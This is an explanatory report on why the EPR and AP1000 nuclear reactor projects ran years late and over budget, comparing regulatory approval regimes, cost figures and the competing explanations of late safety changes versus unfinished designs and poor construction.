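# Safety requirements, design changes and delay in the EPR and AP1000 reactor programmes, and what they imply for heavily verified AI

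## The two reactor designs, how they are approved, and how late and costly they were

The EPR and the AP1000 are designs for large nuclear power reactors. Both are pressurised-water reactors, the most common kind. Pumps drive water through the core at a pressure too high for it to boil, and the hot water makes steam in a separate circuit to turn a turbine. French and German firms developed the EPR (originally the European Pressurised Reactor), which now runs at Olkiluoto in Finland, Flamanville in France and Taishan in China. Two more are under construction at Hinkley Point in England. The American company Westinghouse developed the AP1000. Chinese utilities built the first four, at Sanmen and Haiyang. Georgia Power and its partners built two at Vogtle in Georgia, and the owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned two more, half built, in 2017.

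Every one of these projects ran years late. *Sizewell C* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Public Accounts Committee, put the longest EPR delays at 14 years and found no comparable nuclear station anywhere that was finished on time and on budget. People often cite the two programmes as proof that safety review and late redesign delay complex projects, and the same worry arises over AI systems whose makers would have to show that they are safe before releasing them. Whether the reactors prove this depends on what caused the delays.

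### What the designers were after

In 1979 a stuck valve and misread instruments let part of the core melt at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the containment building held. Seven years later a reactor at Chernobyl, which had no containment building, exploded and scattered radioactive material across Europe. Until then designers had mostly tried to prevent a core from melting, but afterwards they also had to plan for what would happen if one did.

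The EPR grew directly out of that change. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), an audit that the French state utility EDF commissioned from the industrialist Jean-Martin Folz, traces the design to a Franco-German rapprochement in the late 1980s. The reactor builders Framatome and Siemens joined forces to sell a new generation of plant worldwide. By 1992 their work and EDF's had converged on a single project, a cross between France's newest reactor, the N4, and Germany's, the Konvoi. The safety authorities of both countries approved its main safety options in principle in 1995. The designers wanted to cut the probability of a major accident by a factor of ten, to keep a molten core inside the building if one occurred, and to withstand an aircraft crash. They also wanted a more powerful reactor that would run for 60 years and spend less time shut for maintenance, so safety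 was not the only reason for the design's size.

Much of the added safety comes from redundancy. A "train" is a complete set of pumps, pipes, valves and power supplies that can do a safety job by itself. The EPR has four independent trains where the N4 had two. If an accident knocks out one, a second fails by chance and a third is down for repair, the fourth still cools the core. Two concrete shells surround the reactor, the inner one lined with steel. Below the reactor is the core catcher, a chamber where molten fuel would spread out thinly and solidify under cooling water instead of melting through the foundations.

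All this takes a lot of construction. Folz counts 400,000 tonnes of concrete, 1.8 times the N4's, on a base slab four metres thick, with more than 1,000 rooms, about 15,000 valves and 4,000 kilometres of cable. He finds hardly any new technology in the EPR. Apart from the core catcher, the main novelties were new only to EDF and the French regulator, since German Konvoi plants already used them. The EPR's size and tightly packed layout made it hard to build, much more than any need for new technology.

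Westinghouse answered the same worries by removing equipment. A conventional plant that loses its cooling depends on pumps, which need electricity, so the builder must supply emergency diesel generators and backups for them. The AP1000 instead relies on passive cooling, which uses gravity, compressed gas, evaporation and the tendency of warm fluids to rise. If coolant escapes, valves open and water drains from tanks above the core. Steam condenses on the inside of a steel containment vessel and runs back down. A concrete shield building surrounds the vessel, and water from a large tank on its roof trickles over the steel and evaporates, while air rising through the gap carries off the heat. These systems should keep the plant cool for 72 hours with no outside power and no action by its operators. The AP1000 also has no core catcher, so if the fuel melted, operators would flood the space around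 the reactor vessel to hold the fuel inside it.

Designers responded to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl by making the EPR more elaborate and the AP1000 simpler, at least on paper. Both ran late. This is some evidence against the simplest safety explanation, that extra safety equipment caused the delays, but the process of satisfying regulators could still have caused them.

### Who has to say yes, and when

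The four Western countries differ less in how much they demand than in when they settle it.

The United States tries to settle most questions before construction. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to grant a construction permit first and an operating licence at the end, so owners could face new objections after a plant was built. Under the newer procedure, Westinghouse applies for design certification. The NRC reviews the standard design once and approves it by issuing a rule, so plants that use the design need not reopen the settled questions. The AP1000 was certified in 2006 and received an amended certification in 2011. A utility then applies for a combined licence, which allows it to build a plant at a particular site and, subject to conditions, run it.

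The conditions are a long list of inspections, tests and analyses, each with a criterion for passing, and the builder must complete the list before loading fuel. The NRC then makes a 103(g) finding. It did so for Vogtle 4 on 28 July 2023. According to Georgia Power (2023), this meant that the unit conformed to its licence and that the company needed no further NRC finding to load fuel. Loading was complete on 19 August, according to the company's monitoring report to the state.

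The design can still be changed during construction. The licensee may alter lower-level details on its own if it documents the change and finds that it does not affect certain safety limits. It needs the NRC's agreement before it departs from the top-level description of the design. The drawback of settling the design early is that a discrepancy found on site can become a licensing matter even if it makes nothing less safe.

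Britain's approval process starts with a less demanding review and has no definite end. In the Generic Design Assessment (GDA), regulators review a reactor design before anyone applies for a licence to build it at a particular site. The EPR passed in 2012. *Hinkley Point C project update*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), describes the reference design as Flamanville 3 with a small number of significant modifications to meet British rules. Passing the GDA does not give permission to build. The operator also needs a site licence, which requires it to control its own design changes and to stop at agreed points until the regulator consents to the next step.

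The duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) applies throughout. The operator must keep making the plant safer until a further improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth. This duty continues after a design has passed, so the design can be reopened because of lessons from elsewhere. ONR records that in the ten years after the GDA, the design changed further because of the 2011 Fukushima accident, international expectations and experience at the other EPR sites.

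In France, the government authorises a nuclear plant by decree. EDF received its decree for Flamanville in April 2007 and poured the first concrete that December. Such a decree fixes the main features but leaves many details for the company and the nuclear safety authority to work through during construction. The authority examines detailed studies and major components as they arrive, and must agree again before fuel is loaded and at later steps of start-up.

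Finland's approval process has more political stages, but its technical review is similar. The government takes a decision in principle, which parliament must ratify, and later grants a construction licence and an operating licence. STUK, the radiation and nuclear safety authority, advises on each. Between the two licences, the builder submits detailed designs of individual systems and components to STUK, which must approve them before manufacture or installation. At Olkiluoto, the suppliers went through this rolling review under a contract to deliver a complete plant at a fixed price.

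Engineers use the term "design freeze" for the point after which a design may change only through formal control. American law imposes a freeze at certification, while elsewhere the builder must impose its own. A freeze is less useful if the design is only an outline, because the details can still change.

### Reading the dates and the prices

Delay is hard to measure because forecasts do not always use the same end point. Folz explains that, by convention, a reactor's construction time runs from the first nuclear concrete, meaning the start of the base slab, to commercial service, when the plant is on the grid at its rated power. Earlier earthworks do not count. Fuel loading comes five to ten months before commercial service, and public announcements sometimes confuse the two. In 2006 EDF promised that Flamanville would enter commercial service in June 2012, but by 2010 it was forecasting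 a date for grid connection, and by 2015 a date for fuel loading. Using an earlier milestone in a later forecast makes the delay look several months shorter.

Costs are also hard to compare. Economists prefer to use overnight cost, which leaves out interest during construction, as if the plant were built in a night. Interest depends on who borrows and for how long, so two identical plants can differ widely in total cost if one takes twice as long to build. Inflation also matters, because a sum in 2005 euros can't be compared directly with one in 2023 euros. An overrun is the gap between the first official estimate and the final cost, so a low estimate increases it just as a high final cost does.

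The figures below for the European plants come from Folz, the French state auditors' report *La filière EPR* (Cour des comptes, 2025) and, for Hinkley Point C, EDF's *2025 annual results* (2026) and press reports. The Taishan figures also come from Folz. "Current" sums add up what builders spent at the time, without correcting for inflation.

| Plant | First concrete | Promised | Actual or forecast | First cost | Latest cost | Prices | With interest? |
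|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 (EPR) | Oct 2005 | 48 months | about 210 months, to Apr 2023 | €2.3bn | €9.6bn | current | no |
| Flamanville 3 (EPR), construction | Dec 2007 | 54 months | 204 months to the grid, 216 to full power (Dec 2025) | €3.3bn | €13.2bn | 2005, then 2015 | no |
| Flamanville 3, total investment | as above | as above | as above | none comparable | €23.7bn | 2023 | yes |
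| Taishan 1 and 2 (EPR) | Oct 2009, Apr 2010 | 52 months | 110 and 113 months | 50bn yuan, or 60bn with its margin | about 95bn yuan | not stated | not stated |
| Hinkley Point C (two EPRs) | Dec 2018 | Unit 1 by end of 2025, 84 months | Unit 1 in 2030, 133 to 144 months | £18bn | £35bn | 2015 | no |
| Sanmen 1 and 2 (AP1000) | Apr and Dec 2009 | about 55 months | 113 and 107 months | no official figure | no official figure | – | – |
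| Haiyang 1 and 2 (AP1000) | Sept 2009, June 2010 | about 55 months | 109 and 103 months | no official figure | no official figure | – | – |
| Vogtle 3 and 4 (AP1000), Georgia Power only | Mar and Nov 2013 | Apr 2016 and Apr 2017 | about 125 months each, to July 2023 and Apr 2024 | $6.4bn | $10.2bn | current | first yes, latest no |
| V.C. Summer 2 and 3 (AP1000) | Mar and Nov 2013 | 2016 and 2019 | none: owners stopped work in July 2017 | $9.8bn | about $9bn spent | current | first no, latest unclear |

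Some of these rows need a warning.

The Olkiluoto figures show the cost to the plant's builders, Areva and Siemens. The Finnish owner's cost was different because the consortium had offered the reactor for a fixed €3bn. The builders therefore took most of the loss, and the Cour des comptes counts the project among the causes of Areva's break-up.

People often misquote Flamanville's cost because several correct figures are in circulation. The Cour des comptes reports that, in 2023 prices, EDF puts construction alone at €15.6bn. Spare parts, the first load of fuel, pre-operating staff and other owner's costs add €2.5bn, and provisions for dismantling and contingencies bring the overnight cost to €18.4bn. Financing adds €4.2bn, for EDF's total of €22.6bn. The Cour's own total is €23.7bn, mainly because it includes about €1bn of borrowing costs that EDF had not capitalised, along with some spending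 from the first phase of operation.

On EDF's narrower measure, Flamanville cost about four times its 2006 estimate of €3.3bn. The ratio is somewhat lower after inflation, because the estimate is in 2005 euros and the later figure is in 2015 euros. The National Audit Office's *Sizewell C* (2026) also gives a multiple of four for both Flamanville and Olkiluoto. The €23.7bn figure is about seven times the 2006 estimate, but the two are not directly comparable because the estimate left out interest and owner's costs and used 2005 prices. The estimate was also far too optimistic.

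The size of Taishan's cost overrun depends on the baseline. Folz reports an overrun of 60%, which is correct against a budget of 60 billion yuan. But that budget was 50 billion "with a flexibility of 20%", and measured from 50 billion the overrun is 90%. Folz's numbers deserve some caution, because he received them while working for a minority shareholder in the plant and the National Audit Office says that China does not report costs.

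Hinkley Point C has the only forecast in the table that can still change. The estimate was £18bn at its launch in 2016, according to BSS/AFP's *UK's Hinkley Point nuclear plant costs raised to £35 bn* (2026). EDF raised it to £25–26bn in 2022, £31–34bn in January 2024 and £35bn in February 2026. The 2026 forecast has Unit 1 starting in 2030, and EDF said a further 12-month delay would cost another £1bn. It attributed the latest delay to the electromechanical work, which is the fitting of pipes, cables and equipment. All of these sums are in 2015 pounds. The Cour des comptes notes that the £34bn of 2024 was already £46.5bn at the prices builders will actually pay. The starting date of December 2018 comes from World Nuclear News' *EDF highlights Hinkley Point C's positive impacts*.

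The Vogtle row covers only Georgia Power's costs. The Georgia Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity prices, approved an in-service cost of $6.447bn and a start for Unit 3 by 1 April 2016. Unit 3 entered service on 31 July 2023 and Unit 4 on 29 April 2024, as Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 4 enters commercial operation* (2024) records. By then the company's share of the capital cost was about $10.2bn. An in-service cost normally includes financing, which a capital cost excludes, so the true increase was larger than the difference between the two figures. Georgia Power owns a little under half of the new units. Scaling up its capital cost in proportion gives something over $20bn for the whole project before interest, though the owners did not split the late costs strictly by share.

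With those cautions, construction times varied more by country than by design, although the promised times were similar. Outside Britain, every promise given in months from first concrete was between 48 and 55 months. In China, both designs took about nine years, roughly double the promise. The American AP1000s took a little over ten years, and the French and Finnish EPRs took more than seventeen. If the design and its safety features determined the construction time, the EPRs at Taishan and Flamanville should have taken more similar lengths of time. However, later projects could learn from earlier ones, and Chinese builders had advantages unrelated to regulation, so this comparison cannot settle much without a closer look at why even the Chinese units were late.

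### Where the money went, and the question that leaves

The Cour des comptes breaks down Areva's costs at Olkiluoto by category, in current euros. Purchases of equipment and materials more than doubled, from €614m in the 2003 estimate to €1,435m. Engineering and project management together grew about sixfold, from €314m to €1,961m, and civil works also grew sixfold. Commissioning, which means testing and starting up the plant, rose from a barely credible €10m to €1,282m.

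Engineering and project management are indirect costs, a category that also includes supervision, administration and temporary facilities but excludes materials, equipment and the labour that installs them. Indirect costs rise with delay because supervisors are paid even when their crews cannot work, and a site that stays open for seventeen years needs fences and offices throughout. So a large rise in indirect costs may be a result of delay, whatever first caused the delay. It may also reflect more paperwork for regulators or repeated redesign, and Areva's accounts do not separate these causes.

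The cause of rework, meaning redesigning, rebuilding or retesting something already done, is just as ambiguous. If inspectors reject a weld and a crew has to cut it out and redo it, some observers will blame a strict safety standard and others the bad weld. Both explanations have some merit, but the contract often included the standard from the start.

A further complication is first-of-a-kind costs, which fall on the first plant built to a design and which later copies may avoid. They include the costs of finishing the drawings, qualifying suppliers and working out the order of assembly. The National Audit Office points out that the recent EPR projects were each their country's first, and that each adapted the design to local regulations. The planned station at Sizewell, in eastern England, is meant to avoid this by copying about 85% of Hinkley Point's above-ground design. Where national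 rules differ, a utility pays some first-of-a-kind costs again in each new country. Safety regulation does cause these repeated costs, but they come from differences between national regulators and would remain even if no regulator ever changed its requirements.

Testing the claim that safety requirements delayed these reactors therefore means answering two questions: how much of each overrun came from safety requirements, and how much of that part came from their arriving late, as changes made for safety reasons after detailed design, purchasing or construction had begun. If, for illustration, safety requirements explained a third of an overrun and half of that third was due to late arrival, late safety changes would account for a sixth of the overrun. An early requirement can make a plant expensive, but a competent estimate will already include it. A late one can cost far more than the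 same change made on paper, because the builder must also tear out finished work, renegotiate contracts and keep other crews waiting.

Real changes are hard to sort this way. The core catcher, for example, was included in the EPR's design early on for safety reasons, and it was not a late surprise to EDF. Yet in the analysis of Flamanville's overrun that Folz reproduces, EDF lists it among works missing from the original contracts and classes it as a change of scope, separate from the effects of regulation. People could therefore blame either safety or planning for its contribution to the overrun.

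## The view that changing safety requirements caused the delays

People who blame safety regulation for the overruns point to different problems with it. *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, by Ted Nordhaus for the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear American think tank he founded, argues that regulators demand far more safety than the risks justify. *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an essay from the Institute for Progress, another American think tank, puts more weight on rules that change during construction. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the British prime minister, the economist John Fingleton (2025) mainly blames the way regulators and companies make decisions.

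These complaints are compatible. But since a competent estimate already covers the rules in force, the argument explains overruns best when it concerns change.

### From a new requirement to a late plant

Safety requirements usually change when someone discovers a new way for a reactor to fail. In the 1970s American regulators tended to respond by requiring a specific defence against each new type of failure, and they often applied the requirement to plants already under construction. The energy analyst Charles Komonoff, whom the Institute for Progress quotes, counted 21 official guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978.

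A design change is easy to make on paper. If a pipe has to pass through a beam, the designer can draw the beam with a hole in it. Once a factory has made the beam, someone must decide whether to cut the hole on site, strengthen the beam or move the pipe, and moving the pipe may mean moving whatever runs beside it. Larger changes affect more of the plant. At Hinkley Point C, according to Fingleton, a backup control system that British regulators expected needed more equipment cabinets and more air conditioning to cool them, which required two more floors.

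Engineers then have to repeat their analysis. Extra weight changes how a building shakes in an earthquake, so they must recheck the equipment inside and perhaps the foundations, and the regulator must accept the new calculations. Even small changes could require a long procedure. At Diablo Canyon in California, when two components obstructed each other, the crew had to tag and record the problem, an engineer had to assess it and draw a solution, and someone had to approve the drawing before work resumed. The Institute for Progress quotes an account in which this took days or weeks and happened thousands of times.

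Suppliers add to the delay. Makers of nuclear-grade parts must test and document them in great detail, even when the parts are made of the same material as ordinary ones. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, found that some nuclear-grade components cost 50 times as much as their industrial equivalents. Many manufacturers avoid this work, so a builder who needs a part to a new specification may have few firms to ask, and the supplier may have to repeat its tests before it can deliver.

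Meanwhile, managers have to find work for up to 5,000 construction workers. A 1980 study of craft workers on American nuclear sites found that they lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 hours to redoing work. The Institute for Progress blames much of this lost time on constantly changing designs. That is plausible, but crews also wait for materials when managers order them late, and bad workmanship also causes rework.

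### What waiting costs in interest

Until a plant sells electricity, its builder pays interest on everything spent so far. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of 10 billion, in any currency, and the builder spends this evenly over T years. Lenders charge an annual rate r, compounded continuously. Money spent at time t gathers interest for the remaining T − t years, so by completion each unit of it has grown to e^(r(T − t)). Averaging this over the whole construction period gives the factor by which interest multiplies the overnight cost:

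(e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

At 7 per cent, the factor is 1.24 for a six-year build and 1.57 for a twelve-year build, so the bill at completion is about 12.4 billion and 15.7 billion respectively. The builder pays over 3 billion more for the same concrete, equipment and labour because the work took longer.

By the same arithmetic, late changes are much more expensive than early ones. If the six-year project stops for a year after its first year, when the builder has spent only a sixth of the money, the pause adds about 0.2 billion to the final bill. A year's pause just before opening adds 0.9 billion. Wages for idle staff would be extra.

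However, interest does not explain most of the overruns in the table of reactor costs above. Flamanville's construction cost roughly quadrupled even excluding interest. The amount of work must also have increased, or the number of people on site and the time they spent there. Interest is also no help in identifying the cause of a delay, because a lender charges the same whether the builder is waiting for a regulator or for a contractor to repair a weld.

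### Evidence from American reactors

Nordhaus's best evidence is the history of American reactor costs, which he says rose in two distinct jumps. The first followed a 1971 federal court ruling, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that nuclear licensing had to comply fully with a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for two years while officials rewrote their standards. Reactors finished under the new rules took over two years longer on average and cost about 25% more. The second jump followed the Three Mile Island accident. Reactors that were under construction at the time and later finished had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier reactors and a median construction time 2.2 times as long.

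This is good evidence that new rules can badly damage projects already under way, but the second comparison probably exaggerates the damage. Plants that were already running late were more likely to be unfinished when the accident happened, so the later group would have included more troubled projects even if the rules had not changed.

Opponents reply that costs were rising before Three Mile Island, and they blame America's failure to settle on a standard design. Nordhaus answers that the Calvert Cliffs ruling explains part of the earlier rise. He adds that France standardised its reactors and still paid more for each new class. He accepts that standardisation helps, and that inflation and utilities with little reason to control costs also contributed to rising costs.

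Some of the new rules were also hard to object to. The Institute for Progress notes that American reactor designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant at Bodega Bay, near California's San Andreas fault. An industry that builds before it understands the hazards will have to make some safety changes late.

For the EPR, Nordhaus points to the quantity of equipment and materials. He estimates that it needs around twice as much steel and cement per unit of capacity as any earlier commercial reactor. Folz's figures suggest a smaller increase for concrete, to about 1.6 times the N4's after adjusting for the EPR's higher output. But this argument applies more to the original price than to the overrun, because EDF had known about the four safety trains and the double containment for years when it made its estimate for Flamanville.

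Rod Adams's claim about the AP1000 fits an overrun much better. In Atomic Insights' *NRC’s imposition of Aircraft Impact rule played a major role*, he argues that a 2009 rule on aircraft crashes made Westinghouse reopen a design that the regulator had already certified. The NRC (2026) has since attached a conditional end date to the rule. Engineers had to revise the certified parts instead of finishing the detailed drawings before construction. If he is right, regulation and an unfinished design are not always rival explanations, because a late safety change can be the reason the design is unfinished.

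Adams has a financial interest in the subject because he is managing partner of Nucleation Capital, a venture capital firm that invests in nuclear companies, and those companies could gain from lighter regulation. He admits that the builders made other mistakes, and Reason's *Nuclear Power Regulators Scrap Rule* (2026) reports his view that it is difficult, if not impossible, to put an exact price on the delays.

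### The British review

Fingleton's review carries more official weight than any of these essays. The prime minister asked him and four colleagues to find ways to deliver nuclear projects faster without making them less safe. Fingleton concluded that Britain had become "the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects" and that regulation was central to the country's decline as a nuclear power.

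He argues that part of the problem is that too many bodies have a say and nobody is in charge. A single defence project can face six regulators. At Winfrith, a disused reactor site in Dorset, contractors had been removing asbestos for four years under an approved plan when responsibility passed to a different regulator. The approval lapsed, and the site's operator had to obtain a second asbestos licence although its contractor already held one. The work went ahead in the same way as before, but a year late and at an extra cost of about £8.5m. This is the review's clearest example of a changed requirement causing delay with no gain in safety.

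Fingleton also thinks regulators' decisions are out of proportion to the risk. His main example is ONR's target for the radiation dose that a nuclear site may give a member of the public in normal operation. Below this level, inspectors need not press for further improvement. ONR starts from a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, which British safety policy treats as broadly acceptable, and assumes that each sievert of radiation dose carries a 5% risk of fatal cancer. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, almost all of it from natural sources and medical procedures.

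Safety targets have also become stricter. ONR's predecessor lowered its dose targets in 2006 because typical doses in the industry had fallen, while estimates of the risk had hardly changed. "Relevant good practice", the established methods that inspectors use as a benchmark, can become stricter in the same way. Each new plant that does better than the last can raise the standard for the next one, even if nobody has discovered a new danger. This matters to the argument because it means regulators' expectations can change without any new law or accident.

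Regulators can also apply the wrong benchmark. During the GDA of a Japanese boiling-water reactor, some ONR inspectors objected to how high the design would lift loads of spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit from Sizewell B, a fundamentally different type of plant. One alternative would have needed a ramp 230 metres long. The regulator eventually accepted the original design, after the company had spent considerable time and money defending it.

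Fingleton sees a preference for process over outcome behind such cases. Officials face punishment for allowing mistakes but get no reward for projects that go well, so they protect themselves with procedure. Operators do much the same. Each must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its plant is safe enough. Fingleton believes these documents have grown so long that no single person can read and understand them, so they may fail in their main purpose.

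He blames operators as well as regulators. Operators rarely challenge a regulator, because they fear delay and damage to their reputation, and because weak competition gives them little reason to save money. One operator told the review that it had rejected modular manufacturing, in which factories make large sections of a plant for assembly on site, although the method could have saved substantial time and money. The operator saw risk in changing an existing design and thought that the regulator would not like it, but the regulator said that nobody had asked.

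That story only partly supports the case against regulation. It shows that fear of a regulator can delay a project even when the regulator has demanded nothing, but it also shows that a company gave up large savings without asking. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for more proportionate earthquake protection in a new building and saved about £94m and nine months.

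### The recommendations and the government's response

Fingleton made 47 recommendations. He wanted ministers to define how much nuclear risk is tolerable, and a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation to settle disputes between regulators. ONR would take the lead until Parliament could create the commission. Operators would write shorter safety cases for their own use, and would have to reduce risk only until the cost became disproportionate, rather than grossly disproportionate. British regulators would rely more on approvals by trusted foreign regulators, and would aim to judge a new reactor design within two years and license it within another year. Contracts would reward companies for avoiding needless extras.

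Twenty-seven of the recommendations, more than half the list, come from his chapters on environmental assessment and planning. Several concern waste and decommissioning, and most of the rest would shorten the years before construction. They therefore have little bearing on why a plant took seventeen years from first concrete.

In March 2026 the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. Ministers were more cautious than Fingleton on some points. They said they would define "grossly disproportionate" in law, whereas he had wanted to replace the test, and they kept the legal dose limits and the standard assumption that any dose of radiation, however small, carries some risk. According to World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations*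 (2026), the Chancellor wrote to regulators and companies asking them to remove "gold-plated" processes, and ONR's chief executive welcomed the plan.

Progress since then has been uneven. ONR became interim lead regulator and convened the first meeting of the bodies it now coordinates, as it explains in *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026). It also consulted on new principles for assessing safety cases, with a final version due in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). But Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September. Some measures were more than 90 days late. In late November, Bradstock's *UK Races to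 Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (2026) still gave the end of 2027 as the government's target.

The UK government says the reforms could avoid months of delay and hundreds of millions of pounds in overruns at Hinkley Point C and Sizewell C, whereas Fingleton thinks they could save Sizewell C alone billions of pounds and years of delay. The government's figure is small compared with the £17bn rise in Hinkley's forecast cost, in 2015 prices. But it can't be used to measure the harm regulation has already done there, because a reform in 2027 comes too late to undo a design EDF has largely built.

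### What critics reply

Fingleton himself records several objections. Defenders of ONR's dose targets say the targets only tell inspectors when to stop pressing for improvements and do not bind anyone. He answers that ONR describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", and that companies and inspectors treat them as real targets. Critics of the standard model of radiation risk think it overestimates the danger of low doses, but the main international bodies still regard it as the best tool available.

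Some people also feared for ONR's independence if it reported to a government department that promotes nuclear power, and Fingleton left that question open. Others opposed moving the regulation of radioactive substances from the Environment Agency to ONR, telling him that the overlap caused relatively little trouble and that a transfer would disrupt an agency already undergoing major change. Fingleton recommended giving ONR the same powers as the Environment Agency, so that the two could agree on which should lead at each site.

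To let people speak openly, Fingleton did not cite the consultation responses or the material behind his case studies, so readers cannot check whether a regulator would describe the same events differently. The cases also come from people with grievances about particular decisions. They show that regulators sometimes impose pointless costs, but not what share of an overrun came from regulation.

### What should be true if the view is right

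If changing safety requirements caused most of the delay, auditors should be able to trace large parts of an overrun to new demands from regulators. Schedules should have held reasonably well before those demands and slipped after them. Faulty welds, missing drawings and late deliveries should account for little of the delay, except where a safety change caused them. A missing drawing, for example, should count as an effect of a safety change only if records link it to that change.

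If the view is right, builders should also finish the same design close to schedule in a country where the regulator leaves it alone. But both reactor types took about twice as long as promised in China, which at first seems to count against the view. A defender would have to show that safety changes, including any passed on from projects abroad, caused much of the Chinese delay too.

Later copies provide another test, because if late changes were the main problem, a second plant built under settled rules should be much quicker and cheaper than the first. Nordhaus predicts that no amount of repetition will bring the EPR close to the cost of earlier French reactors, because every copy contains the same additional concrete and equipment. A repeat EPR built for close to that cost would refute his prediction. It would be consistent with the view that late changes were the main problem, but wouldn't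 prove it, because crews and suppliers also improve with practice.

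## The view that unfinished designs and poor execution caused the delays

Auditors and monitors who examined these projects from the inside have mostly blamed the builders. They say companies began construction with much of the design unfinished, relied on firms that had not built a reactor for many years, and signed contracts that gave those firms little reason to help one another.

An unfinished design does much the same damage as a late safety change, because in both cases drawings arrive after crews have started building. But a company can usually avoid the problem by waiting for its own drawings, while it can't always foresee a new rule. The EPR's builders did not wait, for reasons that go back to the reactor's early history.

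### The race between Areva and EDF

In 2001 the reactor builder Framatome became part of Areva, a new French company that also supplied nuclear fuel. Areva planned to sell complete EPRs in France and abroad. Its president expected to profit mainly from the fuel and servicing that customers would buy afterwards, a strategy known as the "Nespresso model", after the coffee machines. EDF had always directed the building of its own plants. It wanted to export that method and refused to buy a finished plant from anyone. The French state was the main shareholder in both companies and did not choose between them, according to an earlier Cour des comptes report on the EPR, published in 2020.

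Areva sold its first EPR to the Finnish utility TVO in 2003. The following June, EDF's president told his board that the Finns were two years ahead and that it would be unwise to let the gap grow too wide. He had reservations about the EPR, which he saw as a stopgap until truly new designs arrived, but the board voted unanimously to build one. The Cour concludes that the race led both companies to start hastily, without enough detailed design work.

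EDF signed its main contracts for Flamanville when engineers had done only 10 to 40% of the necessary studies, depending on the contract. It had extrapolated from the older N4 reactor to estimate that the engineering would take 5 million hours, but it took 22 million. Engineers made nearly 4,500 changes during construction, and crews regularly had to stop and wait for the engineers to catch up. The prices of eleven of the twelve main contracts rose by 100% to 700%. EDF admitted in a 2015 internal document that it had started the project before its studies were sufficiently advanced, and the admission is more credible because EDF wrote it for its own managers rather than the public.

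The schedule was also unrealistic from the start. EDF promised 54 months, and the Cour suspects that it did so partly to avoid looking much slower than Areva, which had promised 48. The median construction time worldwide between 1996 and 2000 was 121 months. Flamanville took 204 months to reach the grid, 150 more than EDF promised but only 83 more than that median. By that measure, the low estimate accounts for nearly half of the overrun. However, construction was slow in the late 1990s, and the median had been as low as 59 months in the decade before. Measured against 59 months, the estimate accounts for almost none of the overrun. A first-of-a-kind plant should take longer than the median in any period, so a realistic estimate would probably have been well above 59 months.

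According to the Cour, safety requirements still played a part, because EDF underestimated how much the stricter requirements and higher output would affect construction. The Cour links the 4,500 changes to that mistake. It also attributes some of the difficulty to French and German safety demands that were not always consistent. But these demands predated EDF's estimate, so the problems they caused reflect bad planning more than late safety changes.

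The French safety authority told the Cour that EDF's application for permission to build had lacked detail. As a result, expert reviewers examined basic matters such as the control system and the accident studies in detail only after the government had authorised the plant. Because the design was unfinished, part of the safety review took place during construction, when a regulator's ordinary questions can look like late demands.

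### Concrete and forgings at Olkiluoto

Olkiluoto 3 was the first reactor ordered in Western Europe for 15 years, and its problems began with the foundations. While crews poured the base slab in 2005, they changed the concrete mix to keep the pumps from clogging and the concrete from drying out. According to STUK (2023), the Finnish regulator, it and the owner learned of the change only months later, when test results for the finished concrete arrived. Some batches contained too much water. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the investigation stopped work for eight weeks and that the builders had to add another layer of concrete. Yet nobody doubted that the original concrete would perform safely, according to World Nuclear News' *New operation date for Olkiluoto 3*.

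The next fault was in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps a reactor's cooling water at high pressure. Its makers had to recast four of the five forgings because the metal had not cooled properly: a propeller that should have circulated the water in the cooling pond was not running. The owner, the supplier and STUK had all surveyed the factory and missed the problem.

STUK then investigated how the consortium of Areva and Siemens passed safety requirements on to its subcontractors. It found that the companies lacked a shared understanding of what nuclear work required. KHL's *Further reactor delays* (2008) quotes STUK's conclusion that the consortium had "not fully complied with expectations concerning a good safety culture". World Nuclear News' *Olkiluoto pipe welding 'deficient', says regulator* reports that STUK later found the builders had not followed instructions for welding pipes or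 supervising the welders. By then the control system was also threatening the schedule.

No rule had changed in any of these cases, so they are evidence against the builders, but they were small compared with the total delay. The eight-week stoppage was about 1% of Olkiluoto's overrun of roughly 162 months. It had wider effects, since the completion date had slipped by more than a year within 19 months of the start, and the concrete was the largest cause. But about twelve more years of delay followed.

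Some people blamed these troubles on Areva's inexperience, because it had never directed the construction of a whole power station. The Cour answers that EDF had plenty of such experience and did no better at Flamanville. A broader loss of skill could explain both cases. Work at Flamanville began about 15 years after work on Civaux 2, France's last reactor before the EPR. The industry now readily cites this gap as an excuse, but the Cour found that nobody had considered it when EDF decided to build.

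### What went wrong at Vogtle

The US Department of Energy reached similar conclusions about the AP1000. A slide in its *Advanced Nuclear Pathways to Commercial Liftoff Webinar* (2023) lists the root causes of Vogtle's problems and separates those the project's leaders could control from those they could not. The list begins with incomplete design, a schedule that lacked detail and flexibility, and inadequate quality assurance (the checks and records that show whether work meets its specification).

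The department also named poor risk assessment, designs that were hard to build, a shortage of experienced workers and the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Vogtle Unit 3 Has Started Commercial Operations. What’s Next for the AP1000?*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. These causes led to rework, late deliveries, low productivity, and high absence and turnover. This summary does not include new safety requirements, but the Center adds that at least one new NRC requirement forced design changes in 2009.

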